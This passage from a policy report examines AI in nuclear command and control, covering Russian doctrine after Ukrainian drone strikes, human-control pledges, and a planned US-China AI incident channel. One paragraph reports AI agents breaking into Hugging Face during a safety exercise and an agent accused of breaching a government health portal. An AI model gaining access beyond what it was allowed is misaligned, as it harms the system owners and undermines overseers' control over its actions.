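Ukraine has also used drones against Russia's nuclear warning system. In May 2024 it damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and days later it attacked another near Orsk. American officials were worried because these radars help Russia detect nuclear missiles. There is no good public evidence that AI guided the drones, so the attacks show more about entanglement than about AI.

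Russia responded to Spider's Web with conventional weapons. Putin told President Trump that he would have to retaliate, and within days Russia fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Kyiv and other cities. Russia called the strikes a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts", but it had already been launching similar attacks, so the size of the reprisal is hard to judge.

### What Russia's doctrine allows

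Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, seven months before the attack. Under the new doctrine, Russia may consider nuclear use if it receives reliable information that many aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off towards it and are crossing its border. It may also use nuclear weapons in response to conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. The new doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

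Spider's Web did not fit the drone clause neatly, because trucks carried the drones into Russia and they took off there. Another condition, found in both versions of the doctrine, seems closer. It allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical state or military sites if the damage would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. Russian officials could have applied it to the attack on the bombers, and to the attacks on the radars a year earlier.

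But Russia did not need those bombers to retaliate. It keeps most of its nuclear striking power on land-based missiles and submarines, and it still had other radars and satellites after losing the use of one site. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit the gap. Russia was also not losing the war, and it could punish Ukraine without breaking an 80-year record of nuclear non-use. In the formal models, *L* was low and *F* was high.

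Russia's restraint after Spider's Web is good evidence that the conditions in its doctrine don't automatically trigger nuclear use. It is little evidence of how Russia would respond if NATO destroyed a fifth of its bombers, or if the target were a submarine base and a nuclear-armed enemy's forces were already on alert. If AI later lets an attacker find and hit many dispersed targets at once, an attack could also do far more damage than Spider's Web did, enough to put the target country's ability to retaliate in doubt.

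### Promises of human control

American policy requires a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner quote this wording from Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress, where the command also said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions.

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress included a policy statement that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the rule that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Officials can cite the statement as a legal text, but it does not set a maximum error rate or list forbidden software. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022.

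The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as nearly theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought the Chinese regarded any American proposal for limits as a trap. But in Peru that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

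The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This is narrower than the newspaper's description of an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. China and the United States could each run their entire warning networks on machine learning without breaking the leaders' promise.

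In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep AI in their command systems under human control and to publish policies committing to this. More than 110 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not settle what human control means. Four months later, in September, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there were still no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. He considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and wants the major nuclear powers to start by formally committing to it.

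### The US-China channel

In late September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, their governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government in November.

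The US-China alert channel was still under development on 12 November, according to the EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had established an AI dialogue with China. He also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command.

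War on the Rocks compares these arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, since neither government accepted inspection, enforcement or limits on its AI. A hotline cannot prevent a warning system from failing, but it could help after an AI agent does something its owner did not intend. The Straits Times warns that software could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the victim minutes to decide whether the other government ordered an attack.

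VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal. Neither target was a nuclear system. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorised access would probably be one reason to use the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

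The channel would work only if the government knew about the incident and its rival believed the explanation. A state that had just launched a deliberate cyberattack would have a strong incentive to blame a runaway agent. The channel could therefore allow time to check the explanation, but the rival would still need evidence.

### What a human in the loop leaves uncovered

Suppose one program merges satellite and radar data, another estimates the chance of an attack, and a third writes a summary and ranks four responses. The president reads the summary and picks the top-ranked response. A human has made the decision, as her government promised, but software shaped everything she knew about it.

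Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the greater danger lies here. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. A pledge about launch decisions protects that authority but barely covers the sensors and analysis, and it does not cover the conventional intelligence systems that inform the same leaders.

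American policy covers more than the Biden-Xi statement because it also mentions the actions that inform a decision. But a human can be in the loop at every stage without having the time to read the evidence, the skill to question it or permission to stop the process. Kimball worries that commanders will receive a list of options from an algorithm and overlook a better one that is not on it. An officer who approves each option on that list would satisfy most definitions of human control.

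A pledge that a human will decide also does not guarantee how much time that person will have. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one panellist argued that slowness has value in a nuclear crisis because diplomats need time to talk and leaders need time to hold back.

The largest gap may be that neither the launch pledges nor the UN resolution restricts AI-assisted conventional attacks on another state's bombers, radars or missile launchers. Sisson has proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that two governments do not use the term for different amounts of automation. Neither government has endorsed these scholars' proposals.

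### What secrecy hides

Most of the documented examples are American, partly because the US government publishes its requests to software contractors, US commanders testify to Congress and US companies advertise their contracts. The number of public examples therefore depends on openness as well as AI use, and does not by itself show that the United States uses far more nuclear-related AI than Russia or China.

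Public information about American systems is also limited. Requests for proposals show what an office wants and contracts show what it has paid for, but test results and errors usually stay classified. Companies benefit from making their systems sound capable, and officials who want to reassure the public may emphasise that a human makes the final decision. Both can be truthful without disclosing how often the software is wrong.

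Secrecy can also make the software more dangerous. If China can't tell whether an American tracking system works, it may assume the worst and put more missiles on alert. The United States can't judge how dangerous a conventional strike near a Russian base would be if it doesn't know whether a Russian warning system is reliable. Governments have some good reasons to hide these details, since an enemy could exploit a system's known weaknesses.

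Nuclear-armed militaries could still release aggregate figures, such as the number of false warnings each year and how often officers overrule the software, without revealing how the software works. NORAD stopped publishing its counts of warning conferences in the mid-1980s, before machine learning could have affected them.
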